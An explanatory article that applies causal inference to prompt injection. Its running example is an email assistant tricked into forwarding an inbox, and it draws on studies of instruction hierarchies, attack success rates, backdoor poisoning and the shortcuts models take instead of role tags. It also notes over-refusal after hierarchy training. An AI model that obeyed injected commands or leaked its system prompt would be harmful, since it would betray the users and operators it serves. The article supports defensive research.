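# Causal analysis of injected instructions that bypass the system prompt in language models

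## What does it mean for an injected instruction to bypass the system prompt?

Prompt injection is an attack on applications that rely on a language model, a program that produces text by predicting one word fragment after another. The attacker plants a command in text that the model will process, such as a web page or an email, and the model carries it out even though the attacker has no authority over the application. Researchers have written about the attack since 2022. Causal analysis of the attack means finding which part of the input produced an output, and through which steps inside the model. The basic method is to change one part, hold the rest fixed and compare the results.

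Suppose a company runs an email assistant for its staff. In the system prompt, which precedes every conversation, the developers instruct the model to summarise incoming messages and never act on them. The model can also call functions for sending and forwarding mail, which other features of the product need. An employee asks for a summary of the latest message, which comes from outside the company and contains a proposed meeting time and an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. If the assistant works as intended, its summary mentions the meeting and perhaps the odd request. If it calls the forwarding function, the injected instruction has bypassed the system prompt. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar case to explain the danger.

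### One stream of text, divided by tags

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a language model's whole input as a single continuous stream of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The system prompt, the user's questions, fetched documents and the model's own earlier output follow one another, and the stream does not separate the model's rules from the material it reads.

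A model fresh from its first training, on large amounts of ordinary text, only continues what it receives. Given the question "What is 1+1?", as Ye and colleagues note, it might respond with "What is 2+2?". Early users got around this by typing "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it, so that an answer became the likely continuation. Developers later made answering the default through instruction tuning, which is further training on examples that pair instructions with good responses. They also replaced the typed labels with role tags, special tokens that the application inserts to mark where each piece of text came from. In the email example the roles look like this:

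| Role | Text in the email example | Intended authority |
|---|---|---|
| System | The developers' rule: summarise, never act | Highest |
| User | The employee's request for a summary | Below the system prompt |
| Assistant | The model's earlier replies and function calls | Lower |
| Tool | The email itself, which a mail-reading function returns | Lowest: information only |

Many recent models also have a role for their own reasoning, which they generate before answering. The model should trust and act on text tagged as reasoning. Text tagged as tool output comes from outside, so the model should use it without following any instructions in it.

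### What happens inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and later experiments depend on a few of their parts. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention lets every position draw information from earlier positions, with weights that depend on the content of both, and a small network then processes what attention has gathered. The layer adds its results to the vector that was already there. This running sum is the residual stream. If h(ℓ, t) is the vector after layer ℓ at token position t, then

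h(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ−1, t) + whatever layer ℓ adds at position t.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logits z give the next-token probabilities:

P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(w)), with the sum running over all tokens w.

The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the stream and runs the model again.

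Whether the email assistant writes a summary or calls the forwarding function therefore depends on the probabilities at one position, the last token of the input before the model's next action. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) call this the pre-action token in *Readable Before Actionable*. Anything from the system prompt or the email that affects the choice has to reach that position through attention.

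Attention also has to carry information from the tool tag, which comes slightly before the email, to the word "forward". How much the vector for that word reflects the tag depends on training. Nothing in the standard architecture prevents a token in a tool message from affecting the output as strongly as a token in the system prompt. Wallace and colleagues listed an architectural change, special embeddings (input vectors) for messages at different levels, as future work.

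### The instruction hierarchy

Since the architecture does not enforce an order of authority, developers try to train models to follow one. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI compared the models of 2024 to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They proposed an instruction hierarchy, in which system messages outrank user messages and user messages outrank text from tools. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction if it is aligned, meaning that it fits the goals and limits set by higher-ranking instructions. It should ignore a misaligned instruction, which opposes those goals or is unrelated to them, or refuse if it cannot proceed while ignoring it.

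They built training examples for both aligned and misaligned instructions. For aligned instructions, they split a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and placed the pieces at different levels of the hierarchy. They then trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the undivided request. For misaligned instructions, they trained the model to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction. This second target is already causal in form, since the output should be the same with or without the injection.

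The group trained GPT-3.5 Turbo with the method and compared it with a model fine-tuned similarly but without hierarchy examples. Robustness improved by up to 63% on the main evaluations and by up to 34% on attack types left out of the training data, including injections through tools other than a web browser. Training also worked far better than only stating the hierarchy in a system message. On two test sets designed to provoke excessive caution, the trained model refused more harmless requests than the baseline. The group expected powerful attacks to still succeed.

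They also simplified the treatment of browsing and tool use by counting every embedded instruction as misaligned, although their own definition allows for aligned ones, such as a link on a sports page that invites the reader to click for the score. This matters for the email case because a blanket rule suits an assistant that must never act on mail, but works less well for an agent whose user has asked it to follow the directions on a page.

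*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) later refined the ranking into five levels. It repeats the common diagnosis that language models have no mechanism for telling instructions from data. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), providers now deliberately train models to prioritise some roles over others. Ordinary training data strengthens this priority, because chat logs and agent records mostly show models complying with text in the privileged roles. A model therefore favours system and user text even outside the harness, the software that assembles its input and inserts the tags. Because this tendency is learned, it can fail on inputs unlike those in training.

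### Bypass as missing authority

The employee who asks the email assistant for a summary in Spanish gives a legitimate instruction, because the choice of language fits within the task set by the system prompt. If the same employee tells the assistant to ignore its rule and forward the inbox, that is a direct injection, because the command arrives in the user's turn and the developers don't allow it. The sentence in the outsider's email is an indirect injection. It arrives in a document that a tool has fetched, and the employee may never see it. Direct injections usually work against the application's operator, while indirect ones usually work against its user.

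Jailbreaks overlap with both. They are attempts to defeat safety behaviour the model learned in training, such as refusing to help with weapons, and they need not conflict with any system prompt.

An injected instruction bypasses the system prompt when it affects the output even though the system prompt withholds authority from it. The definition doesn't depend on whether the wording is harmful. Yu and colleagues give the example of a request to add 24 and 76. The request is an instruction if the user's message presents it as something to execute, but data if the message presents it as a note to summarise. Putting it in quotation marks changes neither case. A model that answers "100" to the second message has followed an unauthorised command, even though no one was harmed. Conversely, if the company allowed its staff to forward mail through the assistant, the outsider's sentence would become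 an authorised instruction once the employee typed it.

For this reason, a filter that looks for suspicious phrases may stop many attacks but is not enough. In *Know Thy Enemy*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2026) built training data that includes injected instructions from the same domain as the system prompt and on a related topic. They consider these harder cases than commands that stray far from the task. They train a model to list every instruction in its input and judge each one against the scope of the system prompt.

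The definition also has to allow the email to influence the summary in legitimate ways. If the outsider changes the meeting from ten o'clock to noon, the summary should change too, and a good summary may well report that the sender asked for the inbox. The system prompt permits the injected sentence to affect the output as content, so the sentence bypasses the system prompt only when the model treats it as a command.

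Tests that only record whether the model executed the command miss part of this. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *SecFid* that a model can avoid execution by processing the injected text as data or by suppressing it. Both look equally secure in such tests, but an assistant that silently drops part of a message has failed to summarise it. So it is wrong to require that injected text have "no effect at all" on the email assistant, and a formal measure of bypass has to specify which effect it counts.

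### How often current models follow injected instructions

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model follows the injected instruction. Many reports also give the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. That figure suits the email case better, because an outsider whose first message fails can send another.

In independent tests from late 2026, the success rate of prompt injection varied widely between models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs safety tests on new models and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, within 15 attacks, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a model with openly available weights,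 came last at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Developers publish their own figures in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a release. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) includes Anthropic's results on an indirect-injection benchmark, where the attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 was 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. In the same comparison, the rate within 15 attempts was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These July figures may not be comparable with the later ones, because Gray Swan's tracker lists results under version 2.0 of its benchmark.

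The route of the attack also seems to matter. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time, while indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. These figures would show that the tool channel itself makes the model more vulnerable only if the same commands had arrived by both routes under otherwise equal conditions.

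Rates also depend on the surrounding product. For Claude Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker, one who adjusts the attack to the target, succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment and on 2.09% once Anthropic switched on additional safeguards. In a browser, the rate before safeguards was about 31%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a rate of zero for the successor across 129 browser scenarios. The rate with safeguards is the relevant one for a buyer, but measuring how the model itself handles an injected command requires the rate without them, since a filter can stop an attack that the model would have carried out.

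Low attack success rates on fixed benchmarks can mislead, because adaptive attackers succeed far more often. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, reached success rates above 90% against most of 12 defences, although the original evaluations of the majority of the 12 had found rates near zero. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a public competition on indirect injection with similar results. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models, and that at least one attack succeeded against every model.

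All of these numbers count actions, but the same action can have different causes. Suppose the email assistant forwards the inbox. The model may have misread the source, so that its internal states represented the outsider's sentence much as they would represent a request from the employee. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion. Or the model may have correctly represented the sentence as coming from an email and followed the command anyway. The log shows the same function call in both cases. Ye and colleagues raise this problem for earlier experiments that moved instructions from one role to another and often found the output unchanged, a result that fits either explanation. The right repair depends on the cause. If the model misreads the source, engineers have to make the role tag affect its internal states more strongly. If it reads the source correctly, they have to make that information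 have more influence on which action the model chooses.

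## When do observed outputs mislead about what caused them?

The company behind the email assistant logs which messages contained an injected instruction and what the assistant did next. Counting how often the assistant forwarded the inbox after an injection can give a badly wrong estimate of how strongly injections affect it, because sessions that attract attackers may differ from the rest in ways that also affect the assistant. Causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with the effects of changes, has a notation for this problem and several methods for correcting it.

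### A causal model of the assistant

A structural causal model is a set of variables with a rule for each one that computes its value from its direct causes. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, treats each rule as a separate mechanism, which stays the same when someone alters another rule. The email assistant needs four variables:

- S, the system prompt
- U, the untrusted text, which here is the email from outside
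- H, the model's internal state, meaning all the vectors it computes from the input
- Y, the output, such as a summary or a call to the forwarding function

The employee's request stays the same throughout, so it needs no variable. The rules are

H = f(S, U)

Y = g(H, N)

where N stands for the random numbers with which the software picks tokens. As a graph, this gives S → H ← U and H → Y. For a reply of many tokens, the same rules apply again at each token, with the reply so far added to the input.

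An arrow means that a direct effect is possible, while a missing arrow is the stronger assumption that the direct effect is zero. This graph has no arrow directly from U to Y because the email can reach the output only through the network's computations.

Researchers can divide H as finely as their question requires. The survey *SoK* (2025) represents a transformer as a structural causal model in which each layer's neurons form one variable, produced by one function. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) similarly represents the hidden steps of models that reason in vectors instead of words, so that an experimenter can replace one step and let the later ones run as usual.

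### Observing an injection and setting one

The operator do(X = x) represents an intervention that replaces the rule for X with the constant x and leaves every other rule unchanged. The interventional distribution P(Y | do(X = x)) describes Y in this altered model, while the observational distribution P(Y | X = x) describes Y in the original model, among the cases where X happened to equal x. In Pearl's medical example, a doctor who knows only how often symptoms and diseases occur together cannot tell whether removing the symptom would cure the disease.

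Suppose half of the assistant's deployments have a strict system prompt, which spells out the ban on acting on emails, and half have a lax one, which mentions the ban once in passing. The lax prompts are more common in sales departments, whose addresses are public, so injections reach 40% of lax sessions and only 10% of strict ones. The assistant follows 60% of injections under the lax prompt and 10% under the strict one. Out of 1,000 sessions, split evenly, the logs would show this:

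| System prompt | Sessions | With an injection | Injection followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 500 | 50 | 5 |
| Lax | 500 | 200 | 120 |
| Both | 1,000 | 250 | 125 |

The assistant followed 125 of 250 injections, so P(follow | injection) = 0.50. Now suppose a tester inserts injections into sessions chosen at random. Half of them land in strict sessions and half in lax ones, and the result is

P(follow | do(injection)) = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.35.

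The assistant is the same in both calculations. The logs give a higher figure because lax sessions make up half of all sessions but 80% of those with an injection.

The type of department is a confounder here, since it affects both the system prompt and the chance of an attack. It creates a back-door path, injection ← department → system prompt → action, along which the two ends correlate even if injections have no effect at all. To remove this correlation, an analyst looks for a set of variables W that satisfies the back-door criterion. W must block every path that enters X through an arrow pointing into it, and it must contain nothing that X affects. The back-door adjustment formula is then

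P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y = y | X = x, W = w) P(W = w), where the sum is over all w.

The system prompt lies on the path and blocks it, so W can be the system prompt. With that choice, the formula reproduces the 0.35. The unadjusted figure of 0.50 comes from the same sum with P(W = w | X = x) in place of P(W = w), so it weights each kind of prompt by its share of the attacked sessions instead of its share of all sessions.

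The logged success rate can also be too low, because companies may well tighten their prompts where attacks are frequent. If injections reached 40% of the strict sessions and 10% of the lax ones, the logs would contain 50 successes among 250 injections, a rate of 0.20, while inserting injections at random would still give a rate of 0.35.

Adjustment only works if the causal graph is right. Perhaps sales departments also receive longer emails, and length affects whether the assistant obeys. Adjusting for the system prompt alone would then leave a second back-door path open. Pearl stresses that no statistical test on the logs can settle this, because confounding can't be defined in terms of correlations alone.

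Adjusting for more variables can also mislead. If the analyst compares only sessions in which the assistant's reasoning mentioned the command, part of the injection's effect disappears, because the injection caused the mention. Selection can also create a correlation between unrelated variables. For example, two independent coin flips become dependent once we learn that at least one landed tails. A company that stores only sessions with either a suspicious email or an unusual action would create the same kind of dependence between the two in its logs.

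### When the whole prompt is fixed

All of this changes once the analyst holds the complete input fixed. Take every session in which the system prompt was exactly s and the email exactly u. The output in those sessions is g(f(s, u), N). If a tester pastes s and u into the model, the output is again g(f(s, u), N). As the random numbers don't depend on how the text got there, the two distributions are equal:

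P(Y = y | S = s, U = u) = P(Y = y | do(S = s), do(U = u)).

The prompt is the model's entire input. Whatever led an attacker to choose this company, or the company to choose this prompt, can affect the output only through the tokens, which are already fixed.

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, generalizes this equality to models whose random terms are independent. In these models, once all the direct causes of an outcome are fixed, the outcome has the same distribution whether those causes were observed or set. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (2013) gives a broader rule for exchanging the two. Observing a variable and setting it have the same effect on an outcome if, after the arrows leaving the variable are deleted, it is independent of the outcome given the other variables held fixed. In the log example, the injection passes this test once the system prompt is known.

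Anyone who can run the model can therefore measure the effect of a prompt directly, without an adjustment formula, as long as they set the whole prompt and keep the model version and sampling settings the same. The whole prompt includes earlier turns, descriptions of the available functions and anything the application retrieves from stored memory. A log that keeps the email but omits the memory leaves part of the prompt unspecified.

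*Causal Prompting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) draws a graph with a confounder, a hidden variable that stands for biases from the training text and affects both the prompt and the answer. For a given model and a complete prompt, this variable has no further effect. The training text shaped the model's weights, which stay constant from run to run, and a person chose the prompt. The biases are part of the rule that turns the prompt into an answer, so if an irrelevant phrase changes the answer, that change is an effect of the prompt.

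Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models*, use a similar graph but concede that the standard correction does not apply because the query is fixed, so they derive a variant. Both groups report better accuracy than ordinary prompting. This is weak evidence for the hidden confounder, because both methods also sample many chains of reasoning and select new worked examples for the prompt, which could improve accuracy by themselves.

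Observing a variable still gives different results from intervening on it in logs where system prompts and attacks are correlated, in training data, and among internal states that share causes.

### A measure of bypass

With the do-operator, the earlier definition of bypass becomes a number. Let s be a system prompt, u an email and i an injected instruction that demands action a, where s withholds authority from i. Then

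B(s) is the change in the probability of output a caused by adding the injected instruction i to the input u, with the system prompt fixed at s: B(s) = P(Y = a | do(U = u + i), do(S = s)) − P(Y = a | do(U = u), do(S = s)).

The first term is the probability that the model takes the requested action when the email contains the injection. The second is the probability that it takes the same action when the injection is removed and the rest of the email is unchanged.

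B(s) combines standard definitions but is not an established measure in the literature on prompt injection. It is a case of what Pearl calls the average controlled direct effect, which is the change in an outcome when one cause changes and the outcome's other direct causes stay at chosen values. The effect is "direct" relative to a graph that omits H, where S and U point straight to Y.

If the assistant never forwards the inbox without being told to, B(strict) in the log example is 0.10 − 0 = 0.10 and B(lax) is 0.60. Their average over deployments is the earlier figure of 0.35. A company deciding whether to replace its lax prompts needs both values, and it can't work them out from either 0.50 or 0.35.

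Since the prompt is the same in both terms, a tester can estimate B(s) by running the model many times on each version of the email and subtracting one rate from the other. If 100 runs of each version give rates of 10% and 0%, the standard error of the difference is about three percentage points.

The attack success rate corresponds to only the first term of B(s). The two agree when the action is very rare without an injection, as with forwarding a whole inbox, but differ for ordinary actions. Suppose the injection asks the assistant to mark the email as urgent, the system prompt leaves that decision to the assistant's judgement, and the assistant marks 30% of such emails as urgent without the injection. An attack success rate of 40% would mean B(s) = 0.10. B(s) can be negative if the injected command makes the model more cautious.

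The measure counts only action a, so an assistant that only reports the odd request in its summary scores zero, as the definition of bypass requires. B(s) depends on the email and on the wording of the injection, so one value is weak evidence about others, and a serious test has to average over many emails and wordings. Adding a sentence also makes the email longer and may change its topic. To isolate the command's effect, a tester can compare the injection with an added sentence of similar length and subject that contains no command.

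*AgentSentry* (2026), a defence for agents that use tools, uses a closely related comparison. It reruns the agent in four conditions, pairing the original or masked user request with the original or cleaned tool output. Comparing the original and cleaned tool outputs under the masked request shows how the tool's text affects the agent when the user's input is held constant. The four conditions vary the user's request, whereas B(s) sets the system prompt.

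### Causes inside the model

B(s) measures how much the injection affects the output, but it cannot distinguish role confusion from obedience to a source that the model has identified correctly. The two differ in the mediator, the internal variable that carries the injection's effect.

Fixing the prompt does not help identify which internal state caused an output, because each state then has only one value and there is nothing to compare. If the prompts vary, many internal states vary together, because the same words produce them all. Suppose an urgent tone in an email raises one internal quantity that tracks tone and another that causes a function call. The first quantity will predict the call well without affecting it. The back-door path runs from the first quantity to the email's words, and from there through the second quantity to the call.

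Yu and colleagues train probes to recover the source of a passage from a model's hidden states. A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use this information to choose its action. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to intervene on the hidden states, for example by activation patching, which copies a state from one run into another.

Changing the prompt is not a substitute for intervening directly on the model's internal state. *Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Time-Series Causal Discovery* (2026) uses prompts that tell a model to assume mastery of a mathematical concept. The procedure chooses which concept to name, so the problem's difficulty cannot influence the choice, which removes this confounding. The paper does not claim that the prompt sets the model's internal concept exactly, and it notes that the prompt may activate a related concept directly.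 Likewise, inserting a command into an email sets the text precisely, but it may change the model's representations of the source, the tone and much else at once.

Pearl's definitions of direct and indirect effects separate the parts of such a combined influence. With the system prompt fixed, let u be the email without the injection and u′ the email with it, and let Y be 1 if the assistant forwards the inbox and 0 otherwise. Let M be the internal state that represents whose command the model is reading. Y(u′, m) is the output when the email is u′ and M is set to m, and M(u) is the value M takes without intervention when the email is u. E is the average over runs.

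| Effect | Formula | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Total | E[Y(u′)] − E[Y(u)] | The email, with everything that follows from it |
| Controlled direct | E[Y(u′, m)] − E[Y(u, m)] | The email, with M held at a chosen value m |
| Natural direct | E[Y(u′, M(u))] − E[Y(u)] | The email, with M held at its value for the clean email |
| Natural indirect | E[Y(u, M(u′))] − E[Y(u)] | Only M, which takes its value for the injected email |

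The natural direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in a linear system, but they need not in a neural network. For example, an assistant might forward the inbox only if the email contains the command and the model attributes that command to the employee. If the injection always brings about both conditions, its total effect is 1. Adding the injection while keeping M, the model's attribution, at its clean value doesn't cause forwarding, so the natural direct effect is 0. Changing only M doesn't cause forwarding either, because the clean email contains no command to carry out, so the natural indirect effect is also 0.

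Someone who ran only the last of these experiments would conclude that the model's confusion about the source plays no part, although correcting it would stop the attack completely. Pearl's general equation avoids the trap by measuring one of the two effects in reverse:

total effect (u to u′) = natural direct effect (u to u′) − natural indirect effect (u′ to u).

In the example, the reverse indirect effect is the change in output when M is restored to its clean value while the email stays injected. The output falls from 1 to 0, so the effect is −1, and 0 − (−1) = 1.

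In *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, Ganguli and Moraffah (2026) give a model a harmful prompt, replace the value of one internal component with its value from a harmless prompt, and measure how far the next-token probabilities move toward those of the harmless run. Such a shift counts as evidence that the component contributes to the harmful output.

Natural effects are hard to measure in medicine because doing so requires knowing how the same patient would behave both with and without the treatment. With a language model, researchers can repeat a run using the same text and random numbers, so they can compute both outcomes and combine them.

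A mediator can also help when the confounder is unknown. Front-door adjustment first estimates the effect of X on M, then the effect of M on Y, and combines the two:

P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(M = m | X = x) Σ P(Y = y | M = m, X = x′) P(X = x′),

where the outer sum runs over m and the inner one over x′. This requires that M carry the whole effect of X on Y, that no back-door path between X and M be open, and that X block every back-door path between M and Y.

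A company whose logs lack the system prompts cannot make up for this by recording internal states and using the formula, because the second condition fails. The system prompt affects H, so the path injection ← department → system prompt → H stays open. Defences that use front-door adjustment against backdoor attacks must meet the same conditions.

### Effects that the designers did not intend

If a tester adds an injected command to the email and changes nothing else, the output changes, so the path from U through H to Y is causal in the running network. Papers on language models often call a link between some feature of the text and the output "spurious". In statistics, a spurious association is one that would vanish under intervention, like the part of the log figure that came from the type of department. The injected command's influence is spurious only in relation to the mechanism the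 designers intended, in which a command from a tool message would carry no authority.

Back-door adjustment cannot remove the injected text's effect on the output, because that effect is causal and adjustment isolates causal effects. Removing it requires retraining the model, altering its internal states or keeping the text out of its input.

Pearl uses employment law as an example of a similar structure. An applicant's sex may affect their qualifications, and the qualifications may affect the hiring decision, but sex must not affect the decision directly. Likewise, the email may influence the model as content but not as a command. Deleting the email would block both influences, and the company wants to block only the second. Pearl describes this selective blocking with path-specific effects. In the rules for the variables, the input along each unwanted arrow keeps the value it would have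 had without the injection, while the other inputs change normally.

The word "backdoor" causes some confusion here because it has two unrelated meanings. In causal inference, a back-door path is a non-causal connection that an analyst has to block. In a backdoor attack, an attacker sabotages the training process so that a trigger in the input switches on behaviour the attacker chose. The trigger causes that behaviour in the finished model, so the attack does not work through a back-door path between the trigger and the behaviour.

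Confounding can also occur in the training data. If an attacker adds a trigger phrase to certain examples and changes their answers, the phrase and the answers correlate because the attacker caused both, although neither produced the other. A model trained to predict the answers learns to use the phrase, so the phrase becomes a cause of the model's outputs. The same can happen without an attacker whenever a cue correlates with the right behaviour in training, and researchers call the result a shortcut.

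Training data can also distort comparisons between models. In *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested the factual knowledge of older models such as BERT by having them complete sentences. General habits of language use shape both a model's training text and the wording of the test, which opens a back-door path between the choice of model and its score. When the group reworded the prompts about which languages people speak but kept the meaning the same, BERT-large's accuracy ranged from 3.90% to 65.44%. The ranking of the models was unstable for 96.88% of the types of fact tested.

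Each of these answers was still an effect of its prompt. The error is treating the score as a property of the model that would hold for other wordings. Attack success rates can mislead in the same way. A model may do well on a benchmark because its training included similar attacks, and its score would then be weak evidence of how it handles new ones.

### A model's own output as evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe another problem that begins in the training data. In their simplest example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model then has to choose without that information, so it picks a box at random. If it treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, as it did the expert's, it assigns probability one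 to the prize being in that box, when the true probability is still one half.

The group calls such errors delusions. In the records, the location caused the choice, so the choice was evidence about the location. The location did not cause the model's own choice, so the remedy is to treat that choice as an intervention, do(choice), which leaves beliefs about the location unchanged.

For a language model, let θ be something the writers of the training text knew but did not write down, such as their intentions. After three tokens, ordinary conditioning gives

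P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂) P(x₂ | θ, x₁) P(x₁ | θ) P(θ).

If the model itself generated the second token, the factor P(x₂ | θ, x₁) should drop out, because the hidden intention had no part in producing x₂:

P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂) P(x₁ | θ) P(θ).

This is consistent with the point about fixed prompts. With all three tokens fixed, the network produces the same output distribution no matter who wrote them. But the correct inference about θ depends on who wrote them, and the network has learned a single answer for both cases.

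The email assistant could run into the same problem. Suppose that in the training records 10% of operators tolerated exceptions to a ban on acting on emails. Assistants acted on 60% of requests under those operators and on 2% under the rest. Before any action, the chance that the assistant acts is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.02, or about 8%. An injection then gets the assistant to act once. Conditioning on that action raises the probability of a tolerant operator from 10% to 77%, and the chance of a second action to about 47%. Treating the first action as an intervention would leave the chance at 8%.

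The size of the effect depends on what else the model can see. Ortega and colleagues expect it to be small when the other text is very informative about θ, so a clear system prompt should reduce it. They also simulated a game with five slot machines, in which a model imitated an expert who usually chose the best machine. They print three runs in which the model treated its own choices as evidence, and in two of them it settled mostly on a wrong machine. In all three printed runs in which it treated its choices as interventions, it found the best one. The simulation illustrates the mechanism but doesn't estimate the size of the effect in current assistants, which are also trained on the consequences of their own actions.

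One proposed solution is to let the model act during training and then have the expert show what they would have done in the same situation. Recorded conversations alone are not enough in general, because they do not contain the expert's response to the model's mistakes.

Even a model trained this way would be vulnerable to injections. Ortega and colleagues treat text from users as ordinary observation, which is reasonable as long as the text reveals something about who wrote it. But an attacker words an email so that the model will obey it. A sentence that sounds like an operator's instruction may have been good evidence in the training data that an operator wrote it, but it is poor evidence once outsiders can write such sentences on purpose.

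## Why do models rely on cues other than role tags?

A model can also learn shortcuts when developers train it to respect roles. If the developers' instructions always carry the system tag, come first and state the task, the model can fit every training example using position or task type alone, without learning what the tag means. The error appears only on inputs where these cues conflict with the tag, such as an email that contains a well-formed task.

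### Confounding in the training data

Whoever assembles the training conversations fixes several features of each passage at once. Let C be this data-collection process. It determines

- T, the role tag
- P, the position of the passage
- K, the type of text, such as a task or material to work on
- A, the treatment of the passage in the target response, which either carries it out or handles it as data.

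As a graph, this is

T ← C → P

K ← C → A

C causes the tag (T), the position, the type of text and A, so each of the first three predicts A. The designers want the model to compute A from T, but nothing in such data favours T over the position or the type of text.

If each of 1,000 conversations has a system passage followed by a user passage, the rules "carry out the passage with the system tag" and "carry out the first passage" are both right every time. Back-door adjustment cannot separate the two rules, because estimating the tag's effect at a fixed position requires P(A | T = user, P = first), and no conversation has a user passage in first position. If 20 of the 1,000 put the user passage first, the comparison would become possible, but the position rule would still be right 98% of the time, so training would do little to discourage it.

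Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, give a formal condition for the same problem in training that teaches models to reject attacks. Let z be the label of a prompt x, either benign or attack, and φ(x) a surface feature such as a suspicious word. A model can minimise its training loss by relying on the surface feature when

I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent(x); z),

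where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. In the 1,000 conversations, tag and position are equally informative, so the outcome depends on which of them the network picks up more easily.

### Do models trained on roles learn the tag?

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, asked whether models trained to resist injections distinguish the roles or only recognise typical attacks. Ordinary evaluations can't show which, because the attacks appear in the user's text in both training and testing.

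The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on the instruction hierarchy of Wallace and colleagues. Each test prompt told the model to refuse certain requests, and the researchers added a sentence lifting that restriction to either the user's message or the system prompt. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was in the system prompt. A model that went by role should mostly comply when the sentence is in the system prompt, since operators may lift their own restrictions. Before this fine-tuning, the rates were 100% and 74%, so GPT-3.5 had been more sensitive to role. The test set had only 50 samples and the training data was a reconstruction, so the result may not hold for OpenAI's own hierarchy training.

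For their main experiments, the group trained only on harmless examples and tested on attacks, so that a model could not succeed by memorising attack wording. System text always counted as instruction and user text as data. The initial dataset had about 2,300 examples built on 50 system instructions. GPT-4 wrote user inputs that could be read as either data or a request. In one example, the system prompt asks whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user's text is "What if humans could live forever?" The target response is "Hypothetical", which classifies the question instead of answering it.

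The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these examples and later repeated the main tests with Gemma-2-9b-it. In the tests, the system prompt instructed the model to grant access only for the right password. The attacks came from two online games, Gandalf and TensorTrust, and were designed either to extract the system prompt or to make the model grant access. Training on the initial dataset raised the share of attacks that Llama resisted from 10% to 90% on one of the Gandalf sets, but only from 4% to 33% on the two TensorTrust sets.

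Among the failures, the researchers noticed that the model had followed a user's request for a grammar check, a task similar to those in the training system prompts. This suggested that the model identified instructions by task type. To test this, they swapped the contents of the system and user messages in their validation data, and the outputs stayed largely the same. Since the swap changed both the role tag and the position of each text, neither can have been the main cue, and the model was responding to the type of task wherever it appeared.

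The group then added training examples with the message contents swapped, in which the target response followed whatever was now in the system message. With this symmetric dataset, Llama resisted 96% of TensorTrust's extraction attacks and 72% of its hijacking attacks. The new examples break the link between task type and tag in the graph but leave the link between position and tag intact, because the system message still comes first in every example.

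### Closeness to the start of the text

That remaining link led to the second shortcut. System prompts in real products often begin with general remarks, such as a line introducing the assistant, before the main instruction. Inserting such sentences before the main instruction made the model trained on the symmetric dataset much easier to attack. Placing the same sentences after the instruction had a much smaller effect, so the extra length alone does not explain the failure.

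To see what had changed, they built a simpler test. The system prompt asked whether the user's text contained a certain password, and the user's text included an attack meant to make the model begin its reply with a particular word. This let them compare the logits of "Yes", "No" and the attacker's word directly. Without insertions, the model gave the right answer every time. The first inserted sentences raised the logit of the attacker's word and lowered the other two, and accuracy fell below 50%.

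Inserted sentences also carry meaning, which might have distracted the model, so the researchers varied distance alone in two experiments. In one, they put meaningless filler tokens before the main instruction. In the other, they left the text unchanged and altered its position IDs, the numbers that encode each token's place in the sequence. In both experiments, the instruction gradually lost influence as its distance from the start grew. A large jump in position IDs is unfamiliar input and might cause errors by itself, but the filler tokens involve no such jump and gave the same result.

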